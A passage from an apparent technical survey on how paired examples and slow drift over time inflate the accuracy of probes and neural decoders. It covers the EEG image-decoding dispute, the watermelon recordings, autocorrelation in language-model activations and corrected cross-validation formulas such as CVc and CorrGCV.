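A score clearly below chance is useful because it is hard to mistake for success. When leakage raises accuracy from 60% to 85%, the probe simply looks good, but an accuracy of 24% leads researchers to look for the cause. Whether a score is clearly below chance depends on the number of independent groups. If thousands of tokens come from only 50 responses, an accuracy of 43% may be noise.

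If the dataset contains pairs, the researcher can score test rows that have a partner in the training set separately from those that don't. A large gap between the two scores points to pair leakage. As a more general check, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the experimental design variables instead of the measurements. In their example, the run number gives the expected 50% accuracy, but the trial's position within the run gives 0%, which identifies the cause. For a probe, one could replace the activations with the country, template or text length and keep the same split and classifier.

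When paired examples push a probe's accuracy below chance, reversing its predictions raises the measured accuracy but does not make the probe more accurate on new examples. In NQ-Swap, reversal would turn 24.4% into 75.6%. But the probe is wrong so often because its training data contains the partners of the test examples, and a new question has no partner there. On new questions the ordinary probe is right about 56% of the time, so a reversed one would be right about 44% of the time. Reversing the single-reply preference probe would likewise have produced an accuracy of 78%, far above the 54.9% it achieved with a clean split.

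Deciding whether to reverse a probe's predictions after seeing its test score inflates the result even without leakage. With 50 independent test cases, a worthless probe scores 50% on average, but the better of its original and reversed scores averages about 56%. The relationship between a probe's output and the label can still reverse on a different kind of data. To show that it has, a researcher has to choose the direction using some groups from the new data and test it on others.

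## Slow change over time

A recording made over time often lacks the clear boundaries that let a researcher keep each response, question or pair whole when splitting the data. Each measurement resembles the ones just before and after it, and the resemblance fades gradually. If the label also changes slowly, a probe can predict it from the time of each measurement, even when the label and the recording are unrelated. Neuroscientists, who use classifiers much like the probes now applied to language models, have argued about this problem for years.

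### Nonsense correlations

Autocorrelation is similarity between measurements that are close together in a sequence. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule asked why unrelated autocorrelated series so often correlate with each other, and called the results nonsense correlations. In one of his examples, the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England both fell from 1866 to 1911, with a correlation of about 0.95. Two series that each drift in one direction will correlate strongly whatever they measure, and a slowly wandering series often drifts in one direction for a long time.

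The simplest model of a slowly changing series is first-order autoregressive. Each value is the previous value multiplied by a number a, plus independent noise. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of a, and values k steps apart have a correlation of a^k.

Now take two unrelated series of n steps, with step-to-step correlations a and b. Their sample correlation is essentially an average of n products, one for each step. Products that are k steps apart have a correlation of a^k × b^k, or (ab)^k, so the average varies more than it would with independent steps. Its variance is larger by the factor

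1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + … = (1 + ab) / (1 − ab).

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size for the correlation:

n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

A sample of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 51 independent steps when a = b = 0.95, and to about 10 when a = b = 0.99. In a textbook test for 1,000 independent steps, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it is above 0.06 or below −0.06. Two unrelated 1,000-step series with a = b = 0.95 have a correlation outside that range about two thirds of the time.

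If a and b both equal 1, the series are random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The formula then gives zero, and collecting more data no longer helps. The correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5 however long they run.

The formula depends on a and b only through their product, so if either series has no autocorrelation, the effective sample size is n, however slowly the other one changes. Experimenters can often remove the autocorrelation from the labels by putting the conditions in random order, even though they can't stop brain activity from drifting.

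In a deliberately absurd example, Meijer (2021) showed in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* that the firing of many mouse neurons correlated significantly with Bitcoin and Ethereum prices, because firing rates and prices both drift.

Several studies have reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracks the value of an action, meaning the reward an animal expects from it. The usual analysis treated trials as independent, even though action values change slowly as an animal learns and firing rates also drift slowly. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied that analysis to recordings unrelated to the task, including some from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and still identified many "action-value neurons". They then reanalysed neurons from the basal ganglia, the group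 of regions that includes the striatum, with a test that allows for slow drift, and no longer detected action values. These results remove much of the evidence for action-value neurons, though they don't prove that such neurons don't exist.

### Why many dimensions make it worse

A single series follows an unrelated label only by chance, but a probe can combine the hundreds or thousands of coordinates in an activation into almost any slow curve.

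In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction. The squared distance between the positions at two times is proportional to the time between them, multiplied by a random factor. With 1,536 dimensions, this factor typically differs from its average by less than 4%. The distance between two points therefore determines the time between them almost exactly, so every high-dimensional random walk has nearly the same shape.

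Principal component analysis describes that shape. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High dimensional random walks can appear low dimensional*, applied it to random walks as a model of the evolution of influenza viruses. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, corrected some errors in that argument and proved that the components are cosines in time. At step t of n, the walk's position along component k is proportional to

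(1/k) × cos(πkt/n),

and the component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Twelve components hold 95%.

Suppose the label is 0 in the first half of the recording and 1 in the second. The first component, cos(πt/n), falls from its maximum to its minimum and crosses zero halfway, so its sign separates the halves perfectly. A probe can therefore predict the label from the direction with the most variance in the data, even though the walk contains information only about time.

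Other slow labels need a few more components. If the first and last quarters have one label and the middle half has the other, the second component separates them. If the label alternates from quarter to quarter, a weighted sum of the first, third and fifth components classifies about 99% of the steps correctly, with errors only next to the points where the label changes. Forty consecutive blocks, each with its own label, need roughly 40 components. A label that changes at random from step to step would need the fastest cosines, which have almost no variance.

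The proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, but the pattern also appears with fewer dimensions. In simulations by Moore and Ahmed, the first component's average share of the variance stayed close to 60% in ten dimensions, but it varied more from walk to walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein extended the result to first-order autoregressive series, where the components are still cosines but the variance is spread more evenly over them.

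### Test points between, after and among the training points

The steps of a high-dimensional random walk are nearly perpendicular to each other. Common probes, such as the difference of means and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), build their weight vector from the training activations. Steps that the walk takes only at test times are almost perpendicular to that vector and barely change the probe's score. A test point between two training points in time therefore gets a score on the straight line between theirs, and a test point after the last training point gets that point's score, however much later it comes.

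A random split interleaves test points with training points, so a test point nearly always has a training point one or two steps away on each side. If the label changes only once in 1,000 steps, almost every test point lies between training points with the same label, and accuracy is close to 100%.

Testing on a later block of points removes these close neighbours, but it doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose the label changes at step 500 of the 1,000 steps, and a researcher trains on the first 800 and tests on the last 200. The training data end with the second label, so the probe correctly assigns that label to every test point. Its accuracy is 100%, even though it has only learned to tell earlier steps from later ones. If the label changed again halfway through the test block, accuracy would be 50%.

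In a related check, Moore and Ahmed computed principal components on the first half of a random walk and applied them to the second half. The first component's dominance largely disappeared, because the second half moves in new directions.

Holding out blocks can also push accuracy below chance. If two conditions, A and B, alternate in blocks and the researcher holds out one B block, the training points on both sides of it belong to A. If the activations follow a pure random walk, the probe labels the whole block A and scores 0%. A similar problem occurs in balanced datasets, where holding out examples with one label leaves too many with the other label nearby.

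### The dispute over reading images from EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could use half a second of EEG to identify which of 40 classes of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Each of the six participants saw all 50 images of a class in a row, in a single 25-second block. The researchers divided the images into training and test sets regardless of block, so each test image came from a block that also supplied about 40 training images.

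Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Training on the test set?* that the network had recognised blocks instead of images. A linear support vector machine reached 94.0% accuracy on the published recordings. It still reached 90.3% when given a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment of each image's presentation, which is hard to explain if accuracy depends on how the brain processes an image over time.

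Li and colleagues then made new recordings of one person, once with the images grouped by class in blocks and once with the classes randomly interleaved. With interleaved classes, five types of classifier scored between 0.7% and 3.4%, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing. In the most telling test, they gave each block of the interleaved recordings one arbitrary label, although it contained images of many classes. The linear classifier then identified the label of held-out samples with 100% accuracy.

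That figure comes from recordings that still contained slow voltage drift. After a filter removed the slow components, the linear classifier's score on the arbitrary labels fell to 2.7%, but a convolutional network still scored 47.7%. A likely explanation is that the linear classifier relies on average voltages, which the filter flattens, while the network can also detect slow changes in the strength of faster brain rhythms.

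Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) defended the block design in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that slow drift had inflated the original result, and reported about 50% accuracy for their best network after proper filtering. To check whether drift explained the remaining accuracy, they tested networks on EEG recorded during the ten-second blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relies on the time of recording should assign each blank to the class shown before or after it. Chance is 5% when either class counts as correct, and four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

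They also argued that interleaving weakens the responses a classifier needs, because the brain may still be processing one image when an unrelated one appears, and because people notice a category more easily when they see 50 examples in a row. Li and colleagues had also recorded for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, whereas the original sessions lasted about four minutes each. Bored participants would produce weak responses and strong drift.

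The blank-screen test is the best evidence in this reply, but a blank screen may change the EEG enough to mislead a classifier trained on images. The reply's own repeat of the false-label test is less favourable to its case. With one network trained separately for each person, accuracy was 33.5% on true classes recorded in blocks and 19.6% on arbitrary block labels in interleaved recordings. More than half of the advantage over chance could therefore be obtained with labels unrelated to the images. The interleaved session was longer, which may have increased the drift, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

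Accuracy on interleaved recordings stayed low even with more data. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) showed one person 1,000 images from each of the 40 classes in random order. Accuracy was only slightly above chance, though the difference was statistically significant. EEG evidently contains some information about an image's class, but far less than 82.9% accuracy suggests. The experiment doesn't rule out that showing images in blocks produces stronger responses.

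In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons to record signals that contained no brain activity. They recorded each watermelon for over an hour and cut the recordings into 40 blocks of 50 samples, using the timing of the original study. A small convolutional network, with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, identified the "image class" of held-out samples 88.8% of the time.

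That layout has only one block per class, so holding out a whole block leaves no training data for its class. Xu and colleagues therefore held out blocks in two other layouts that repeat each label in several blocks, copied from studies of emotion and of attention to sound. Accuracy fell to chance with both layouts.

| Study and recording | Label | Classifier | Test samples | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
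| Li and colleagues, published data in blocks | Image class | Linear | From training blocks | 94.0% | 2.5% |
| Li and colleagues, published data in blocks | Image class | Linear | From a new person | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Li and colleagues, interleaved, unfiltered | Image class | Linear | From training blocks | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Li and colleagues, interleaved, unfiltered | Arbitrary, one per block | Linear | From training blocks | 100% | 2.5% |
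| Xu and colleagues, watermelons | 40 image classes | Small network | From training blocks | 88.8% | 2.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, watermelons | Four emotions | Small network | From training blocks | 88.7% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, watermelons | Four emotions | Small network | From new blocks | 24.7% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, watermelons | Side attended to | Small network | From training blocks | 82.7% | 50% |
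| Xu and colleagues, watermelons | Side attended to | Small network | From new blocks | 50.0% | 50% |

The drop for a new person is weaker evidence than the other drops, because EEG differs so much between people that even a classifier of genuine responses might fail.

In another watermelon experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the network on 34 of the 40 blocks and tested it on the other six, whose classes it had never seen. It assigned 79% of those samples to a class from a neighbouring block. When the six missing blocks were the earliest ones, it assigned 70% of their samples to the seventh block's class. This is close to the random-walk prediction that test points outside the training period get the label of the training point nearest in time.

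The watermelon results show that a block design alone can produce accuracies as high as the disputed ones. They can't show how much of the roughly 50% accuracy that remained after filtering comes from the images. Xu and colleagues doubt that filtering solves the problem, because they obtained high accuracy in every frequency band. A convincing test would present each class in several separate blocks and hold out whole blocks.

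### Later cases from brain recordings

The mistake is still common, and *CoupleFlow* (2026) measured its effect on classifiers that use EEG to determine which of two voices a person is listening to. The person attends to one side throughout a trial, so a classifier can get the answer by recognising the trial. Testing on EEG segments from the same trials as the training data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. When no trial was split between training and test data, but the two sets shared stories, accuracy rose by at most 2.0 points. Most of the inflation therefore came from properties of the individual recordings, and very little came from the stories.

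Some of the classifiers that *CoupleFlow* examined were tested on the last 10% of each trial. Within each trial, the test data come after the training data but have the same label, so this split fails in the same way as the later test block in the random walk.

When the training and test data can't be split again to remove the effect of slow change, the classifier's errors can still reveal it. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined recordings in which people wrote each letter repeatedly within one period. The classifier's errors were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only between letters with similar shapes. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the classifier was probably relying on the time of recording.

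Neuroscientists often use linear regression to predict brain activity from a language model's activations on the same text, and interpret a good prediction as a sign that the model and the brain process language alike. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, which put sentences from the same passage in both training and test data.

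Feghhi and colleagues built a set of input vectors that contained no language. Sentences close together in one passage got similar vectors, and sentences from different passages got perpendicular ones. Under random splits, these vectors predicted brain activity better than the activations of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Drift may not explain all of this, because the vectors also identify the passage. Sentences in a passage share a topic, and the brain may respond to that topic.

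The random split also reversed the ranking of layers. Early and late layers scored best with the random split, while middle layers scored best when passages were kept whole, so a researcher who used the random split to choose a layer would have chosen one of the worst. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

### Slow change in artificial networks

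Several measurements show that activations change slowly from token to token in a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured autocorrelation in five language models on encyclopedia articles and a broad collection of English text. They centred and scaled each layer's activations, then averaged the products of pairs of activations a given number of tokens apart. Autocorrelation fell with distance, more slowly in deeper layers, and levelled off above zero because each text has its own average activation.

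Subtracting each text's average removes this constant part. The remaining autocorrelation still rose with depth at first, then stayed roughly level in the second half of the network. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the slowly changing part to features that remain active over many tokens, as a feature for a topic might. Removing all the features they could identify at a token reduced the autocorrelation by 44% to 68%.

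Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that a weighted sum of the preceding 500 tokens' activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Part of this is due to geometry, since 500 random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would already account for about a quarter of the variance. They also found that the autocorrelation changes over the course of a text, so a single value of *a* can only approximate it.

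These measurements imply that randomly splitting tokens may inflate a probe's accuracy on any label that stays the same over long stretches of a text, such as the chapter of a story, the current speaker in a dialogue, or whether the model has already made its decisive mistake. Because similarity between tokens grows with depth, a random split may also favour deeper layers for reasons unrelated to the label. Both points are inferences from the measured autocorrelation.

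Holding out whole texts does not stop a probe from recognising token positions. For example, if harmful content tends to come late in conversations, a probe can score well on new conversations by detecting that a token comes late. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed their position controls for this problem.

Agent trajectories very likely have the same structure, but this too is an inference from the token measurements. Consecutive steps share most of their context, so their activations are computed from mostly the same text. Many labels of interest, such as whether the agent has begun an attack, also change rarely. A probe meant to detect when the label changes could look accurate just by distinguishing early steps from late ones.

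Training checkpoints, copies of a network saved at successive points in training, form another slow sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the weights of two image classifiers during training. The variances of the weights' principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Smooth curves in such an analysis are therefore not evidence of distinct stages of learning. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used principal components to compare networks across training in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, and they warn that interpreting principal components of time series requires care. They had a stronger basis for their own interpretation because they computed two known solutions to the task and checked where these fell relative to the curves.

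A small number of components is equally weak evidence. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single input vector until a language model reproduced a text, extending the text one token at a time. In spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 components explained 99% of the variance of the vector's path. A long random walk needs 60 to 70 components to explain the same share. Tarasov and colleagues stress that the low dimension is a property of the path, not of the set of possible solutions.

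These studies measured weights, outputs and an input vector rather than activations, so it is only a plausible inference that a probe on activations could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones by drift alone. A claim that activations change when a network acquires an ability should therefore be based on several training runs, with whole runs held out, and ideally on runs that acquire the ability at different times.

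### Designing around slow change

The most effective remedy is to randomize the order of the conditions before collecting data. The label then has no autocorrelation, and drift cannot predict it. This is often easier for a researcher who writes prompts for a language model than for a neuroscientist. For example, a researcher testing whether activations show which of two people is speaking can randomize the order and length of their turns in each text.

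If conditions have to come in blocks, each label needs several blocks, and their order should vary between sessions or texts. The test set should consist of whole blocks. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data along the boundaries of sessions, blocks or people. Holding out neighbouring blocks with different labels together makes a below-chance score less likely, because the training data on either side no longer bias the probe towards the wrong label for the entire test set.

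The number of blocks limits how well any split can separate the label from time. In the example where the label is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, each label has only one block, so holding out a block leaves only one label in the training data. No method of cross-validation can separate the label from time in such data. The researcher needs another recording in which the label changes at a different time or in the opposite direction.

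A gap between training and test data deals with the points next to the boundary. The researcher discards the rows just before and after each test block, so that no training point is closer than g steps. Statisticians call this h-block cross-validation. For a first-order autoregressive series, the correlation across a gap of g steps is a^g, so bringing it down to a chosen level c takes

g = ln(c) / ln(a) steps.

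With a = 0.95, a gap of 45 steps lowers the correlation to 0.1, and a gap of 90 lowers it to 0.01. With a = 0.99, reaching 0.1 takes 229 steps. The gap also reduces the training data. If 1,000 steps are split into five contiguous folds with a gap of 45 steps, each of the three middle folds leaves 710 steps for training instead of 800.

A gap only works if the similarity between training and test points fades with distance. In a random walk it never does, because a test point's score still includes the last training point's score, however large the gap. The constant part that Cagnetta and Acevedo found in language models doesn't fade within a text either. For tokens, it is safer to hold out whole texts and use a gap only when there is just one long text or trajectory. The researcher should estimate the autocorrelation from the activations before choosing g, since the value of a differs greatly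 between tokens, agent steps and seconds of EEG.

Filtering out slow changes, or subtracting a running average, removes some of the drift. It can also remove a real signal that changes slowly, and the EEG dispute shows that a flexible classifier may still find drift in what remains. A running average must also not extend across the boundary between training and test data, because it would mix test activations into the training data.

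To find out how much time alone could contribute, a researcher can run the same probe and the same split on inputs that encode nothing else, as Feghhi and colleagues did. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain activity from language models, includes such inputs. It defines the similarity of time points i and j as

exp(−|i − j| / ℓ),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades, and derives from these similarities a vector for every time point. If a probe on these vectors predicts the label nearly as well as a probe on the activations, the result is no evidence that the activations represent the label. The comparison should cover several values of ℓ, because a badly chosen one makes the time-only probe look weak. For a significance test, the null distribution must preserve the autocorrelation, which shuffling individual time steps destroys.

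## What cross-validation estimates when data points are correlated

Cross-validation does not require independent data points. A random split of rows, a grouped split and a split by blocks of time can each give a fair estimate, but for different kinds of future case. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020) derives the conditions under which the estimate is unbiased and gives a formula for correcting it when it is biased.

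### The condition for an unbiased score

Cross-validation averages a probe's error over pairs, each made up of a held-out row and the training rows used to predict it. The probe's expected error in use is also an average over pairs, each made up of a future case and the probe's training data. If both kinds of pair have the same joint distribution, cross-validation is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, whatever the probe and the measure of error. This requires held-out rows to be related to their training rows in the same way that future cases will be related to the probe's training data.

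Rabinowicz and Rosset criticise the common belief that correlated data always rule out ordinary cross-validation. Their condition for using it is that the rows not held out are exactly as informative about a held-out label as the training data will be about a future label. This condition ignores the fact that the final probe trains on slightly more rows than the probes in cross-validation.

Suppose annotators label a random tenth of the tokens in each of 50 documents and a probe labels the rest. A row-level split is right here, because the held-out tokens and the tokens the probe will label are both surrounded by training tokens from the same document. If the annotators instead label the first tenth of each document, the tokens the probe will label all come later, often much later, so a random split of the labelled tokens gives too optimistic an estimate even though the documents are the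 same.

The row-level split also gives the wrong estimate if the probe has to label new documents, because they have no tokens in the training set. If 30% of future tokens come from the known documents and 70% from new ones, the right estimate is 0.3 times the accuracy from the row-level split plus 0.7 times the accuracy from the document-level split.

The below-chance scores of paired examples come from the same kind of mismatch, since a new question has no partner in the training set.

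### Correcting the score with a formula

A grouped split meets the condition by changing which rows the probe trains on. Rabinowicz and Rosset instead keep the row-level split and add an estimate of its bias. They call the result CVc. It applies to squared error, which for a label y and a prediction ŷ is

(y − ŷ)² = y² − 2yŷ + ŷ².

If held-out and future rows have inputs from the same distribution, the averages of y² and ŷ² are the same for both, and only the average of the middle term, −2yŷ, differs. A held-out label shares random influences with the training labels of its group. The prediction partly reflects those influences because the probe was fitted to the training labels, so y and ŷ covary more than they will on future cases. The bias is twice this extra covariance.

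For many linear methods, including ridge regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Let hᵢⱼ be the weight of label j in the prediction for row i, which is zero if both rows are in the same fold. Then, for n rows,

CVc = CV + (2/n) × the sum over all i and j of hᵢⱼ(Cᵢⱼ − C*ᵢⱼ).

Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between labels i and j, given the inputs. C*ᵢⱼ is the part of that covariance that a future case would also share with the training data. If future cases come from new groups, C* is zero. If they are new responses from known users, C* contains the covariance due to the user but not that due to the response.

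The size of the correction depends on how much weight a prediction gives to training labels from the held-out row's group. Suppose a predictor always outputs the average training label, the data have 50 groups of 200 rows, and the labels in each group share a random influence with variance v. Leave-one-out cross-validation then needs a correction of only 0.04v. The correction is larger for a probe that can distinguish groups, because it gives much more weight to labels from the same group.

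Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the formula on simulated data with clusters of 50 rows, each divided into five subclusters. With 400 rows, the true squared error on new clusters was 60.0. CVc averaged about 60.1, whether they used the true variances or estimated them from the data. Ordinary cross-validation gave estimates that were too low. The CVc estimate from a single dataset could still be far off, since its standard deviation was 12 to 13.

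They also predicted how much shoppers spent per transaction on Black Friday. They trained the models on all transactions of 100 customers and tested them on 900 other customers. Over 50 repetitions, CVc's estimates were closer to the true error than ordinary cross-validation's for all three models. CVc also picked the best model, which used only the product category, whereas ordinary cross-validation picked a larger one.

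This formula assumes that inputs are drawn independently, but activations from the same response resemble each other. In the toy model of group recognition, suppose 50 responses have random labels of +1 and −1, and the probe is scaled so that its average output for a training response equals that response's label. With d = 1,536 and ρ = 0.2, the squared error is 0.16 under a row-level split and 1.16 on new responses. The correction adds 2 to the row-level error, giving 2.16, which is too high by 1, whereas the uncorrected error was too low by 1. It overshoots because the formula assumes that the average of ŷ² is the same for training and new responses, but the probe's outputs are larger in magnitude for training responses.

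Inputs in the simulated data were also similar within clusters, and CVc still worked. That model had only nine input variables, so it had little capacity to distinguish clusters.

### Extension to classification and deep networks

Most probes predict categories, so squared error is rarely the measure of interest. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the correction to any loss that can be written as

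L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ) × y + L₃(y).

The bias is then the covariance between L₂(ŷ) and y in cross-validation, minus the same covariance for future cases. Every loss for labels of 0 and 1 has this form, where L₂(ŷ) is the loss when the label is 0 minus the loss when it is 1. For a logistic probe with the usual log loss, L₂ is the probe's raw score w·x + b. For the error rate, with predictions of 0 or 1, L₂ is 2ŷ − 1. AUROC does not have this form, but Yuval and Rosset correct the true-positive and false-positive rates at every threshold and recompute AUROC from the corrected rates.

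Predictions of a classifier are usually not weighted sums of labels, so the covariance has to come from simulation:

1. Fit a model with group effects to the data once, to estimate how labels depend on the inputs and how much they vary between groups.
2. Keep the real inputs, draw new random group effects, and generate new labels from the fitted model.
3. Repeat the cross-validation on the simulated labels and record L₂(ŷ) for each held-out row.
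4. After many repetitions, calculate the covariance between these values and the simulated labels, average it over rows, and add it to the original score.

This version is for future cases from new groups. If the inputs carry no information about the label, step 2 amounts to giving each group a random label, as in a control task. If there is a real signal, the simulated labels include an estimate of it, so the method doesn't have to assume that the effects of real signal and group recognition are additive.

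In the toy model with random labels, this correction gives the right error rate of 50%. The row-level split has an error of about 1%, and the covariance term adds about 49 points. Unlike the squared-error version, this correction works because L₁ is now just the share of positive predictions, which is about half for both old and new responses.

Yuval and Rosset simulated a logistic regression on 110 observations from ten entities and five days, and compared models with two, seven and ten inputs. Across 2,000 datasets, ordinary cross-validation reversed the models' true ranking by logistic penalty on new entities and days, while the corrected score ranked them correctly.

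Retraining a deep network hundreds of times takes too much computation, so they proposed two shortcuts. One starts each retraining from the trained network and stops early. The other freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer with a fast approximation. They applied the second to a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. They trained it on about 2,000 images of 100 people and tested it on images of 900 others. The correction removed most of the bias. They expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias, because a partly frozen network cannot adapt fully to the simulated labels.

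The last layer of a classifier is a linear classifier on activations, so the second shortcut should be easy to apply to a probe. Step 1 is harder because the estimated variance between responses grows without limit if all tokens of a response share a label. A probe with 1,536 inputs can also fit 50 response labels perfectly, so the researcher can't tell a real signal from differences between responses. They would have to assume the size of the group effects or restrict the inputs.

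### Ridge regression in high dimensions

*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) covers ridge regression on inputs that are correlated across rows and can have more dimensions than there are rows. Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise the average of (y − w·x)² over the training rows plus a penalty λ|w|². The theory assumes that each label is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus noise.

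Two matrices describe the activations. Σ has d rows and d columns and contains the covariances between coordinates. K has n rows and n columns and contains the correlations between data points, with ones on its diagonal. The covariance between coordinate i of point t and coordinate j of point s is

Σᵢⱼ × Kₜₛ.

For a first-order autoregressive series, Kₜₛ is a^|t−s|. In the toy model, Kₜₛ is ρ for two tokens of the same response and 0 for tokens of different responses.

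Generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, estimates the error on new data without holding anything out. It takes the squared error on the training rows, R_in, and scales it up to allow for overfitting:

R_in / (1 − f₁)².

Here f₁ is the effective number of fitted parameters per training row. It equals (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), where s₁, …, s_d are the variances of the training activations along their principal components, taken around zero. For independent rows, this estimate becomes exact as n and d grow together. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) covers the case where the linear model is wrong.

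Correlated rows break the link between f₁ and overfitting. If neighbouring rows have similar activations and similar noise, weights that fit the noise in one row also fit the noise in its neighbours. The training error then falls further than the number of parameters suggests, and the scaling is too small. Atanasov and colleagues derived a replacement that they call CorrGCV:

R_out ≈ S × f₁/(f₁ − f₂) × R_in.

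- R_out is the expected squared error on a new point unrelated to the training data.
- R_in and f₁ are the same as before.
- f₂ is the average of [k/(k + κ)]² over the n eigenvalues k of K.
- κ is the number for which the average of k/(k + κ) over the same eigenvalues equals f₁.
- S is 1/(κf₁), the factor by which the limited sample raises the effective penalty above λ.

If the rows are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary generalised cross-validation. If they are correlated, the two estimates can differ greatly. For example, with 1,000 steps of an autoregressive series with a = 0.95 and a probe with 100 effective parameters, f₁ is 0.1. Ordinary generalised cross-validation then multiplies the training error by 1.23, while CorrGCV multiplies it by 8.0, because κ is about 2.4, f₂ about 0.048 and S about 4.2.

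Altman's 1990 correction for correlated noise would multiply the training error by S², or about 17.5. Rabinowicz and Rosset tried a version of it and found that it did not match the true error. In Atanasov and colleagues' simulations with strong correlations, only CorrGCV matched the true error and identified the best penalty λ.

CorrGCV makes the demanding assumption that the label noise has the same correlations K as the activations. Label noise here means the part of the label that no weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict. Training error comes partly from signal the probe has missed and partly from this noise. If the correlations match, the same multiplier converts both parts into error on new data. Otherwise each part needs its own multiplier, and the total depends on the unknown amount of noise. Atanasov and colleagues show that in this case no multiplier calculated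 without the noise level is correct in general.

In *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, Lahiry and Tieplova (2026) study a case that CorrGCV excludes, in which the activations are autocorrelated but the noise is independent. They also let different groups of coordinates change at different speeds, which a single matrix K cannot represent. Their method estimates the noise variance and signal strength from the data but requires known autocorrelations and independent coordinates. They call such questions largely unexplored.

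### Test points close in time

CorrGCV estimates the error on points unrelated to the training data. Atanasov and colleagues also calculated the error for test points that are correlated with the training data, and found that it is always lower. A simple approximation worked well in their simulations:

error on nearby points ≈ (1 − q) × R_out,

where q is the share of the test activation's variance that the training activations can predict. The exact formula has another term, which makes the reduction somewhat smaller.

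For a first-order autoregressive series and a test point g steps after the last training point, q is a^(2g). With a = 0.95 and a gap of 5 steps, the measured error is about 40% of the long-run error. A gap of 45 steps lowers the correlation to 0.1 and raises the measured error to about 99% of the long-run error. The 40% figure is still the right one for a probe that is always retrained on data ending five steps before each prediction, because its future cases will be equally close to its training data.

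### Using the formulas on probes

The main obstacle is estimating K. If a series has autocorrelation that depends only on distance, estimating one correlation per distance is far more reliable than estimating every entry of K separately. For grouped data, an intraclass correlation may be enough. Estimating K directly from the similarities between activations is risky because those similarities also depend on Σ. A single K also cannot describe activations in which some features last for a few tokens and others for a whole text.

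The noise condition often fails too. In the running example, all tokens of a response share one correctness label, so the label noise has a correlation close to 1 within a response, while the activations in the toy model have a correlation of only 0.2. Averaging the activations within each response avoids this mismatch. If the responses are unrelated to each other, the averaged rows are independent and ordinary generalised cross-validation applies.

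The theory also assumes normally distributed activations and squared error, whereas most probes are logistic. Atanasov and colleagues expect the results to hold for other distributions, but nobody has proved this for correlated rows. A researcher can train a ridge probe on labels of +1 and −1 and classify by the sign of its output. Every misclassified case then has a squared error of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed the average squared error. An estimated squared error of 0.3, if correct, guarantees at least 70% accuracy for the ridge probe, but not for a logistic probe trained on the same activations.

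A formula such as CorrGCV is most useful when there are too few groups to hold any out. If the data are one long agent trajectory in which the label changes many times, there is no second trajectory to test on, and testing on the last block measures extrapolation from a shortened training set. With two or three long texts, holding one out is possible but removes a third to a half of the training data. CorrGCV uses every row and needs no retraining, so it can compare hundreds of penalties quickly.

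The formulas replace missing groups with assumptions about the correlations, and a few groups give little information about how much groups differ. In Rabinowicz and Rosset's simulations, estimating the variances raised the standard deviation of CVc from 14.4 to 16.0 with six clusters, but only from 11.3 to 11.9 with ten. If the label changes only once in a recording, any formula that appears to separate the label from time relies entirely on the assumed K.

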